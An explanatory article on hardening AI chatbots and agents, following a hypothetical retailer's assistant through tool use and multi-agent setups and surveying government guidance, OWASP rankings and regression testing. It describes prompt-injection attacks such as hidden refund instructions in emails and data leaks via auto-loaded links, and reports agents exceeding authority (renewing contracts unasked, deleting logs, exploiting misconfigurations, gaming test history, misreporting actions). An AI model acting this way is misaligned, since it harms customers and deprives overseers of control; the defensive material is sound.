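# How security teams harden AI applications, from chatbots to agents

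## What changes when a chatbot becomes an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies first used LLMs in chatbots, which can only answer users in writing. Many now run agents, in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software over several steps, often with no person checking each one. Security teams try to stop outsiders from using these systems to harm the company or its customers, and that job was fairly limited while the systems only produced text.

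AI is moving from generating content to acting, Steve Wilson argued in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community of security practitioners. Wilson, who founded a widely used ranking of LLM security risks, said security teams should therefore assume that attackers will sometimes fool AI and should put enforceable limits on what it can reach. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* makes the same point, saying that when an agent fails, the problem is usually a bad outcome and rarely bad output.

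Suppose a retailer starts with a plain customer-support chatbot and extends it three times. The risk at each stage depends on what text enters the model, what the system can change, whose permissions it uses and what a successful attacker could gain.

### One assistant, four versions

When a customer writes to the chatbot on the retailer's website, the software around the model combines the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new message into one block of text. The model continues that text with a reply. The chatbot has no connection to the order database, so it cannot change anything, and it needs no more permissions than an anonymous visitor has.

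A customer can still attack the chatbot by typing instructions that contradict the retailer's. This is direct prompt injection. Prompt injection is any text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* describes how this kind of chatbot can leak its system prompt, give off-topic or harmful replies, and make incorrect recommendations for which the company may be liable. The worst plausible result for the retailer is an embarrassing screenshot, or a promised refund that it then has to dispute. The attack also affects only the attacker's own conversation, because the text they typed doesn't appear in any other customer's chat.

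Customers mostly want to know where their parcel is, so the retailer connects the chatbot to its order records and its support mailbox. Software now searches both and copies whatever looks relevant into the model's input. This retrieval assistant still cannot change an order, but strangers can now write into its input. Anyone can email the support address, and the message may reach the model days later, while the assistant is looking something up for someone else. Security researchers call an attack made this way indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in theirs asking the model to approve it for interview.

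The retrieval assistant also needs an account to read the records. If the retailer gives it one account that can open every order, only the model's behaviour prevents one customer from seeing everyone else's addresses. *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, discusses a company's internal search agent that can either use its own account with access to everything or take on the access rights of the person asking. The coalition expects large leaks if the agent uses its own account.

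A leak is the worst result here, and it can happen even if the model has no tool for sending messages. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker's text can get the model to write an ordinary web link whose address contains private data. If the chat software loads that link automatically, the data goes to the attacker's server.

Next the retailer gives the assistant tools to issue refunds and change delivery addresses. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as a $40 refund on a particular order. The software around the model, which developers often call a harness, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call or a final reply. Many companies connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),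 a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Nothing in this loop checks whether the customer is entitled to the refund unless a developer adds that check.

The assistant is now an agent that issues refunds with the retailer's own credentials, so the payment system receives a valid request from a known service. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges manipulates a program with higher ones. According to David C, prompt injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. In the retailer's case, a stranger could issue refunds and redirect parcels.

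How much harm this causes depends on the other controls in place. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) provides three useful terms. An agent's reach is everything it can access, do or send to. Its blast radius is the harm that remains possible once controls are in force, and its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before a person or another system has to make a separate decision. If the retailer caps automatic refunds at $50 each, one bad refund costs at most $50, but 2,000 of them overnight could cost $100,000, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on the total.

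An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to a document-signing service and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract.

Finally, the retailer splits the work between several agents. The support agent talks to customers and passes money questions to a billing agent and parcel questions to a delivery agent, all in plain English. The support agent no longer holds the refund tool, but it may still be able to trigger refunds by asking the billing agent. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a read-only agent effectively gains write access if another agent makes changes at its request. The split helps only if the billing agent, or the payment system behind it, checks each request independently.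 According to the coalition, there is not yet a reliable way to authorise the meaning of a plain-English request.

In this multi-agent system, each model's input includes messages from the other agents, which look like trusted internal requests. Each agent uses its own credentials, and together they can change whatever any one of them can change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts from four other countries, describes a scenario very close to the retailer's. A company's support agent relies on an outside scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps using old permission decisions that nobody rechecks, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In a companion scenario, the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted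 agent carried out every action. Both scenarios are constructed, so they show how such a failure could unfold, but not how often it does. For the retailer, the worst result is that one email leads to fraud across payments and deliveries and a customer-data leak, which take days to trace.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar attack on websites. Someone types database commands into a web form, and the website passes them to its database, which runs them. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that LLMs allow no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The retailer's instructions and the stranger's email are both just earlier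 parts of that sequence.

Developers label each part of a current model's input with its source, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool, and these labels are meant to determine whose instructions the model follows. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether they do. They took passages of ordinary web text, put each one under every label in turn, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. The researchers then gave four openly available models real user messages under the label for tool output. The classifier still rated the text as 76 to 88 per cent "user" on average, and never more than 20 per cent "tool", so the way the text was written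 affected the rating far more than its label did.

This confusion was associated with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent when it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers left larger ones to future work.

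Not every injection works. When the same researchers hid a plain command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2 per cent of trials. They attribute this to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which gives much less protection against unfamiliar wording. So the retailer cannot treat a model's good record against known attacks as a security boundary.

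The plain chatbot already had this weakness, but the retailer's changes increased the harm it could cause. Kim and colleagues break agent design into seven dimensions and map each to the risks it drives. Outside data, lasting memory and third-party tools give attackers more places to plant text. Access to sensitive data and the ability to act determine how much harm follows. Connecting the mailbox made it easier for a stranger to reach the model, and the refund tool gave the stranger a reason to attack it.

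Practitioners rank prompt injection as a greater danger than public incident records alone would suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August 2026 list put it first for the third year running, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers rarely tried.

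The evidence is firmer for what OWASP calls excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. It rose from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

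### One hostile email and the controls it meets

Suppose someone emails the retailer a complaint about a late parcel and adds an invisible request to refund another customer's order to a new account. The assistant retrieves the email while working on an open case.

The email may first go through a guardrail, a filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs. An input guardrail might catch the hidden line before it reaches the model. An output guardrail, which also checks the model's tool calls, might block the refund because no customer asked for one. Both must recognise something as wrong to stop it, and attackers who adapt their wording often get past them.

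Other controls can hold even when the trick works on the model. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. If the assistant can open only the current customer's orders, it can't reach the other customer's order, whatever the email contains. David C passes on a stricter version from a public exchange between two developers, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Under that rule, an assistant with a stranger's email in its input would have no refund tool.

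A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach or change. If the assistant runs code, for instance to read a spreadsheet attached to the complaint, the retailer would want a sandbox so that hostile code in the file cannot send customer records anywhere.

Human approval means a person must confirm an action before it happens. The retailer might require it for any refund to a new account. The employee needs to see the order, the amount and the destination, because a request to approve "a refund" gives them little to judge. Approval also comes too late for some harms. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read sensitive records, a check before it sends a message does not undo that.

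Monitoring means recording and watching a system in use. The basic record is the trace, which lists in order an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals during one task. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of rejected refund requests that all follow the same email is a useful warning.

Ideally, a red team has sent an email like this to a test copy of the assistant before launch. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or automatically, to find its weaknesses. Once the developers have fixed any weakness the email exposes, they keep the email as a regression test, which they rerun after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools to check that the fix still holds.

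### Who does the work

Product engineering builds the assistant, writes its instructions, connects its tools and fixes the faults that others find. Application security reviews the design and the code, which for an agent increasingly means tracing which outside text can lead to which tool call. The identity and access team issues accounts and credentials, so it decides whether the billing agent has its own account and what that account may do. The AI red team attacks the assistant before release and again after major changes. Job titles vary, and at a small retailer one person may fill several of these roles.

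The security operations centre (SOC) watches the company's systems for attacks and responds to them. If the refund agent starts paying strangers, the SOC has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate steps because a payment service may keep accepting a credential after the agent that held it has stopped.

Responsibilities are less clearly divided between these teams than the list suggests. Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how, after a failure, the model's provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. Responsibility can be similarly unclear inside the retailer. Product engineering chose the refund tool and the identity team approved the account behind it, but perhaps neither took responsibility for deciding whether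 a stranger's email should ever be able to trigger a payment.

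## What official guidance asks security teams to do

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends that organisations deploying an agent have written policies stating who owns the agent's risk and who is legally accountable for it. A client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes the document as the five countries' first joint guidance specifically on agents. The guidance is voluntary but detailed enough to measure companies' practices against.

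### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario. One class, privilege risks, comes from what an agent is allowed to do. Some agents have too much access from the start, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, while others accumulate permissions over time. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments. Attackers can also steal an agent's keys and act under its name.

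Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts running, such as installing an outside component without checking what it can access. One example is the support agent whose scheduling component gives an attacker access to billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in a way nobody wanted, or when someone persuades it to do harm. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require restarts. In another scenario, a malicious employee outside the IT group asks a software-updating agent to install a patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

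Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. Agents may pass an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources, then accept one another's invented results as fact. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents contributed to a wrong payment, each log may record only part of what happened. Investigators also can't rely on rerunning the task, because the same prompt can lead to a different action the next time.

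The classes overlap a good deal. The agencies treat the deletion of the firewall logs as a behaviour problem, but narrower permissions would have prevented it. Security teams will probably find the classes more useful for guiding a design review than for counting incidents.

### Controls from design to operation

The agencies list just over 100 practices under four stages and do not rank them, so a small team gets little help deciding what to do first.

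At the design stage, developers decide where people can interrupt the agent and which steps need approval. They give separate functions to separate agents and put checks wherever information enters or leaves the system. During development, they attack the agent in a sandbox. They also vary the model, the tools and the presence of other agents to see whether its behaviour changes. They restrict the agent to approved versions of approved tools, and keep earlier versions of the system so they can go back to one that worked.

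Deployment starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system, how and why. The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and organisations to rehearse their response to an attacker compromising an agent. Once the agent is running, its owners monitor its tool calls and internal steps as well as its replies. They also regularly test whether it can get around its guardrails and monitors.

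The agencies address the design advice mainly to developers and the operating advice to vendors and the organisations that run agents. A retailer that buys its support agent can't add a missing control point later, so the agencies suggest that buyers use the design list when choosing a product.

Some of these practices are more reliable than others. The agencies recommend arranging the model's input in a clear order of authority, using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and having redundant agents check one another's outputs. These all depend on a model reading text correctly, and Ye and colleagues found that the wording of a passage can outweigh the label meant to mark its source. A payment system that refuses refunds above $50 avoids this weakness because it does not depend on a model.

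### What agents need that chatbots did not

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, though a chatbot that only answers questions can manage without its own identity. They also want organisations to keep a register of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents running, and deny access to any agent or key not on the register. The retailer would need separate identities for its support, billing and delivery agents. If all three shared one account, the payment log would show only that "the assistant" had issued a refund, and nobody could tell which agent to stop.

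Many agents fall short of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the country's technical security guidance. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and that developers often give them long-lived API keys because that is the fastest way to get something working. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to a service. It doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file can use it.

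The agencies also want systems to check permission for each action. Many systems check only once, when the agent starts. Suppose a customer requests a $40 refund for a broken kettle. If the billing agent received general permission to issue refunds at start-up, the payment system will accept any refund it requests. Under the agencies' approach, the agent must request permission for this particular refund from a central service, called a policy decision point. The service checks which agent sent the request and what action it requested, and for a sensitive action the agent receives a short-lived credential. If the retailer's rules also tie each refund to the customer whose case is open, the service will reject a refund for someone else's order, even if a hidden instruction led the agent to request it.

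Much of the technology for this already exists. Fisher and Galluzzo point to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a precise permission, such as one refund on one order. Developers of another specification, Transaction Tokens, are working on how to pass the details of the original request from agent to agent, so that permissions narrow as agents delegate work. None of these tools can verify that the kettle was really broken, so if a dishonest customer persuades the agent to refund their own undamaged order, the request passes every check.

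Separating agents limits how far damage from a compromised one can spread. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in their own domains and keeping agents in closed areas from which they cannot write to the logs. They also suggest dividing roles, so that one agent reads and another acts. Delegated powers should expire, and there should be a record of who granted them. These measures partly address the Coalition for Secure AI's concern that read-only agents can gain write access through another agent. For example, the billing agent could detect that the support agent's authority to request refunds had expired.

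The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by how easily they can be undone, as well as by likelihood and impact, and to require human approval where an error would have serious consequences. Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not recover money it has already paid out. The retailer might therefore hold refunds to new accounts for a day so that staff have time to cancel a bad batch.

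With gradual release, an organisation starts an agent with few permissions and close supervision, gives it more access and independence as test results justify them, and takes them back after failures. The support agent might begin by drafting refunds for an employee to issue. After some months, the retailer could let it issue refunds under $20 by itself, and return it to drafting if the error rate rose.

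Official guidance calls for human approval of risky actions but also warns against asking for it too often. The agencies list system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network as actions that call for review, and they insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. But an agent that talks to outside services may send data out of the network hundreds of times a day. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. They mention a possible remedy from AI companies, in which a person approves a plan for the whole task in advance. The agencies' advice works best if teams reserve approval for actions that are both serious and rare, and rely on narrow permissions for the rest.

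### Low-risk tasks, under ordinary security rules

Even with these controls, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

Their main reason is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. Security evaluation results can change with small changes in wording, they vary by scenario, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They add that agents may behave differently during a test, that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that rules written for human employees do not always work for software that acts alone.

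The retailer's refund agent may not meet this standard, because it handles money and home addresses. The agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they recommend combining human approval with agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions. They evidently expect some readers to go beyond low-risk tasks. It makes sense to treat low-risk tasks as the default limit, and the stricter controls as the minimum for any organisation that goes further.

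The agencies also report no experiments comparing systems that follow their advice with systems that do not, and no figures on how many organisations follow it. Their guidance records what experienced defenders think will help. In at least one area, identity, the US government was not yet following the advice in August, when Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said that it lacked a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

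The agencies also advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same attacks as other systems. As companies build AI into more of their processes, it also gets harder to separate AI risks from other risks. Using existing frameworks lets a company apply methods it already knows, such as access management and incident response, and keeps responsibility with teams that have the power to cut off access.

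An appendix lists prerequisites for deploying agents. Organisations should have strong authentication, encryption, least privilege and credentials that expire when a job ends. They should also use only components they fully understand, manage the risks of outside suppliers, and test their incident response plans regularly. Apart from an item about designing systems so that signs of deception are visible, almost all of these prerequisites could have appeared in guidance on ordinary business software. A company that struggles to meet them is probably not ready for the other hundred items in the guidance.

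### OWASP's two lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project maintains two top-ten lists that are narrower and easier to use than the agencies' guidance. Its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) covers a model that serves as a component inside an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that takes actions, with tools and memory that lasts between sessions. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti, OWASP drew this boundary explicitly for the first time and considers neither list complete without the other.

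For the retailer's plain chatbot, the LLM list is enough. Attacks that run up a company's computing bill rose from tenth place to sixth on that list, which also includes the exposure of hidden instructions and tool descriptions. The agentic list begins with "agent goal hijack", in which malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. These risks start to matter when the retailer adds tools and splits the work between several agents. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes the list's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its bounded task needs. Besides limiting what the billing agent can reach, as least privilege does, least agency limits how many steps it can take without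 checking back.

The 2026 LLM list has a partly empirical basis, unlike the agencies' guidance. It draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. A vote of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The two differed most on misinformation, meaning confident wrong answers, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It ended up seventh. Invicti argues that this is still too low, because a wrong answer inside an agent can turn directly into a wrong action.

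The incident data are also biased, because public databases contain only what somebody discovered and chose to report. A fraud that a company settled quietly is missing. The counts also leave out systems that ran without trouble, so they can't be used to estimate the odds that a particular agent will fail. A security team can use the ranking to check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack, but it would be a mistake to divide a budget in proportion to it. For example, the leak through an automatically loaded link now falls under "improper output handling", ranked tenth, but it may be one of the most serious risks for a retrieval assistant.

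### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST is working on several documents that may eventually give companies more exact guidance. It now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, so the same project can appear under two names.

The broadest guidance is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and attacks that use AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the draft sets out desired outcomes under the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and suggests priorities, but gives no specific instructions for reaching them. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow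 it and have quite different controls.

NIST's planned control overlays will probably be more concrete. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system, and NIST proposes separate ones for LLM assistants, single agents and multi-agent systems.

Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions such as how AI agents differ from other software agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published blog posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), and plans a demonstration project. In mid-November, the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited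 comments on what the project should cover. The six agencies are thus asking companies for strong agent identities while NIST, one of the main bodies that would show them how, is still deciding the scope of its project.

Guidance on incidents has moved faster. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though those that deploy such agents may also use them. The three US agencies tell readers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A refund caused by a hostile email is not primarily a control incident,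 because the attacker instructed it. The invoice agent renewing a contract without authority could be one, and a company that tracks only attacks would miss it.

| Document | Published by | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Published May 2026 |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | Current edition from August 2026 |
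| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | First published December 2025 |
| Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft; NIST reviewing comments in mid-November |
| Control overlays for AI systems | NIST | In development |
| Agent identity project | NIST | Collecting comments in mid-November |

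### Legal duties

None of the documents in the table is binding on private companies by itself, but customers can write such advice into their contracts. Crowell & Moring reported in May 2026 that the US Defense Department planned mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress wanted the department to base them on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. A clause proposed for federal supply contracts would require contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Suppliers whose agents leave only scattered logs would find it hard to comply.

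General laws that don't mention agents also apply to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security, and it makes no exception for leaks that begin with an attacker manipulating a model.

The EU AI Act adds duties, including technical safeguards and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. It classifies systems mainly by their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, although Crowell & Moring also count highly autonomous agents as high-risk. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would probably qualify, but the retailer's refund agent probably would not, no matter how autonomously it acted. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

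## How regression testing works and what it can show

The six agencies consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Regression testing has the narrower aim of checking that what used to work still does. The practice comes from ordinary software, where the same input should always give the same output, so one run of each test is enough. An agent may refuse a fraudulent refund on Monday and pay it on Tuesday though nothing has changed, so testers have to run each case repeatedly and compare pass rates.

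### Turning an attack into a test

Suppose the retailer's red team finds that the complaint email with the hidden refund request works on the assistant. The developers change the refund tool to accept only orders from the customer whose case is open. The attack stops working, and the developers write it up as a test case.

The case needs the hostile email, the ordinary request the assistant was handling when it read the email, and a rule for deciding whether a run failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures. The rule should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently. In a separate guide to its coding agent, Anthropic has the team that owned the incident write the case, which then stays in the suite.

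Next, the developers set the starting state. They build a small test version of the shop with two customers, one late parcel and the hostile email in the mailbox. A simulated payment service records every request and moves no money. Each run starts from a fresh copy, because leftovers from one run can affect the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the history of earlier attempts.

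The simulated tools can return answers recorded during the real incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records each model call, tool call and routing decision, and lets a developer replay some of them while running others with new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent mistook an order number for an amount of money and refunded that amount. The fix is a cap inside the refund tool. If the test replays the tool's old answer, the cap never runs and the test fails even after the fix. Chawla and Koul therefore replay the model's request, run the refund tool live and check that it refuses. Their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code in all six incidents. They wrote the incidents, fixes and checks together, so the results confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how many faults it would catch elsewhere.

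A test like this cannot show whether a new model would fall for the email, because the new model never reads it. The model has to run live for that, and it may then request something the recording doesn't contain. The red-teaming company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent tasks on a new model for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), starting from the point where the hostile text appeared. The report cautions that replaying a task on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. The retailer probably needs replayed tests for every code change, since they cost almost nothing, and live tests whenever the model or its input changes.

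### Checking what the assistant did

An assistant can write "I can't process that refund" after sending the payment, or promise a refund that it never issues. The test should therefore define failure by the assistant's actions. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the test checks the database for the reservation. The retailer's test would check the simulated payment record for a refund on another customer's order.

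Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. But some steps matter for security. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires it to check identity and keep the refund to $100 or less, as well as resolve the ticket. The retailer should also fail any run in which the assistant opens the other customer's order, since that alone exposes an address.

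Testers learn more by recording separately whether the model requested the fraudulent refund and whether the refund went through. If the tool blocked the request, the customer's money is safe, but the email still fooled the model, and someone may later connect that model to a tool that lacks the check.

### Running, comparing and deciding

The team runs the case many times on the current version and on the proposed one, under the same settings. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack success rate from one session may not reproduce in the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The study suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary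 variation would look the same.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing versions. The team sorts each response into an outcome type, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action, and calculates

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g(x) is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x. If 12 of 400 test requests change type, D is 3 per cent and someone reads those 12. The change may be an improvement. The measure also misses errors within a type, such as a refund of $400 where $40 was due. Two runs of the same version will differ on some requests as well, so the retailer should measure that background variation first.

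Then the team decides whether to release. In an example from Anthropic, an insurer's coding agent has a standing instruction not to log the contents of requests and responses. Someone deletes that line while shortening the instructions. The deletion looks safe because other checks already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. In the test, however, the agent logs a whole response, including an untagged text field with a made-up customer's name and phone number. The test fails, the software blocks the change, and the line goes back in.

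If a fault appears only after release, the team may have to roll back. The retailer can restore an old prompt in minutes, but it can return to an old model only while the provider still offers it. Some teams stay on the old model instead of upgrading. Restoring the old prompt or model won't remove notes that the faulty version wrote to the assistant's memory.

### Including ordinary tasks

An assistant that refuses every refund would pass the hostile-email test, so the suite also needs genuine requests, including some that look a little like attacks. A customer might forward a phishing email and ask whether it came from the retailer, or write "ignore my last message, I found the parcel". The assistant should handle both normally.

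In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports testing its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6 per cent of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7 per cent of the permitted ones. Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious requests, 90.3 per cent, but helped with slightly fewer of the permitted ones, 98.4 per cent, a difference that a test using only malicious requests would have missed.

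Filters need the same testing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that screened tool calls. It blocked 6 per cent of the legitimate ones and missed the only attack. One attack is far too few to measure how well the screening works, but a retailer would notice losing 6 per cent of its legitimate calls.

### Changes that should trigger a run

| Change | Example at the retailer | What to look for |
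|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version | Anything, so the whole suite runs |
| Prompt | Someone shortens the standing instructions | Behaviour that depended on a deleted line |
| Tool description | The refund tool's description now mentions "resolving complaints" | Refunds that nobody requested |
| Retrieved data | Email attachments become searchable | Hidden instructions in the new material |
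| Permissions | The billing agent can now change bank details | Old attacks that used to be harmless |
| Memory | The assistant starts keeping notes between chats | Instructions that carry over into later cases |

Published lists of triggers are shorter. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the model, the prompt templates, the method for ranking search results and major updates to the documents. Permissions belong on the list too, because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

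The retailer can't rerun the suite for every incoming email, so it also needs to run it on a schedule. The suite in Anthropic's worked example runs every night and after each configuration change. Nightly runs may also catch a provider's unannounced changes.

Model updates call for the most complete test run because their effects are hard to predict. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but Grok's rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose by 14.9 percentage points.

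*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that an update can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases that used to work. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which cases would break across the updates and tasks studied. A team that saves money by rerunning only the cases that look fragile may therefore miss new failures.

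Some regressions are simply changes in output format. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. If the retailer's filter looks for the refund amount in a particular place, a wrapper like that could make the filter miss it.

A test suite can also miss regressions caused by prompt changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added in April 2026, that limited the coding agent to 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop. It removed the instruction four days after release, and now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to the agent's system prompt. The fault affected code quality, but a narrow suite could also miss the loss of a security rule.

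### From single replies to stored state

A test of the retailer's plain chatbot consists of one message and one reply. A tester asks for the system prompt in various ways, and a program searches the replies for passages from the prompt.

Once the assistant can search the mailbox, the test plants a hostile email there, then simulates another customer asking about a parcel. The test fails if the reply contains someone else's address or a link with private data in it.

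When the assistant has the refund tool, a test covers a sequence in which the customer complains and the assistant looks up the order, reads the email, checks the policy and decides on a refund. Anthropic notes that such tests often need a second model to play the customer, which adds its own variation. Some failures appear only over many steps, such as a series of small refunds that together exceed the daily limit.

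When an assistant has memory, the test has to span more than one session. For example, a hostile email on Monday claims that an account has standing approval for refunds, and the assistant saves this as a note. On Thursday, someone asks for a refund to that account. The test has to keep the note between the two sessions, or it will miss the attack, and then delete it before the next run. In the multi-agent version, the test also checks whether the billing agent verifies the request itself or relies on what the support agent tells it.

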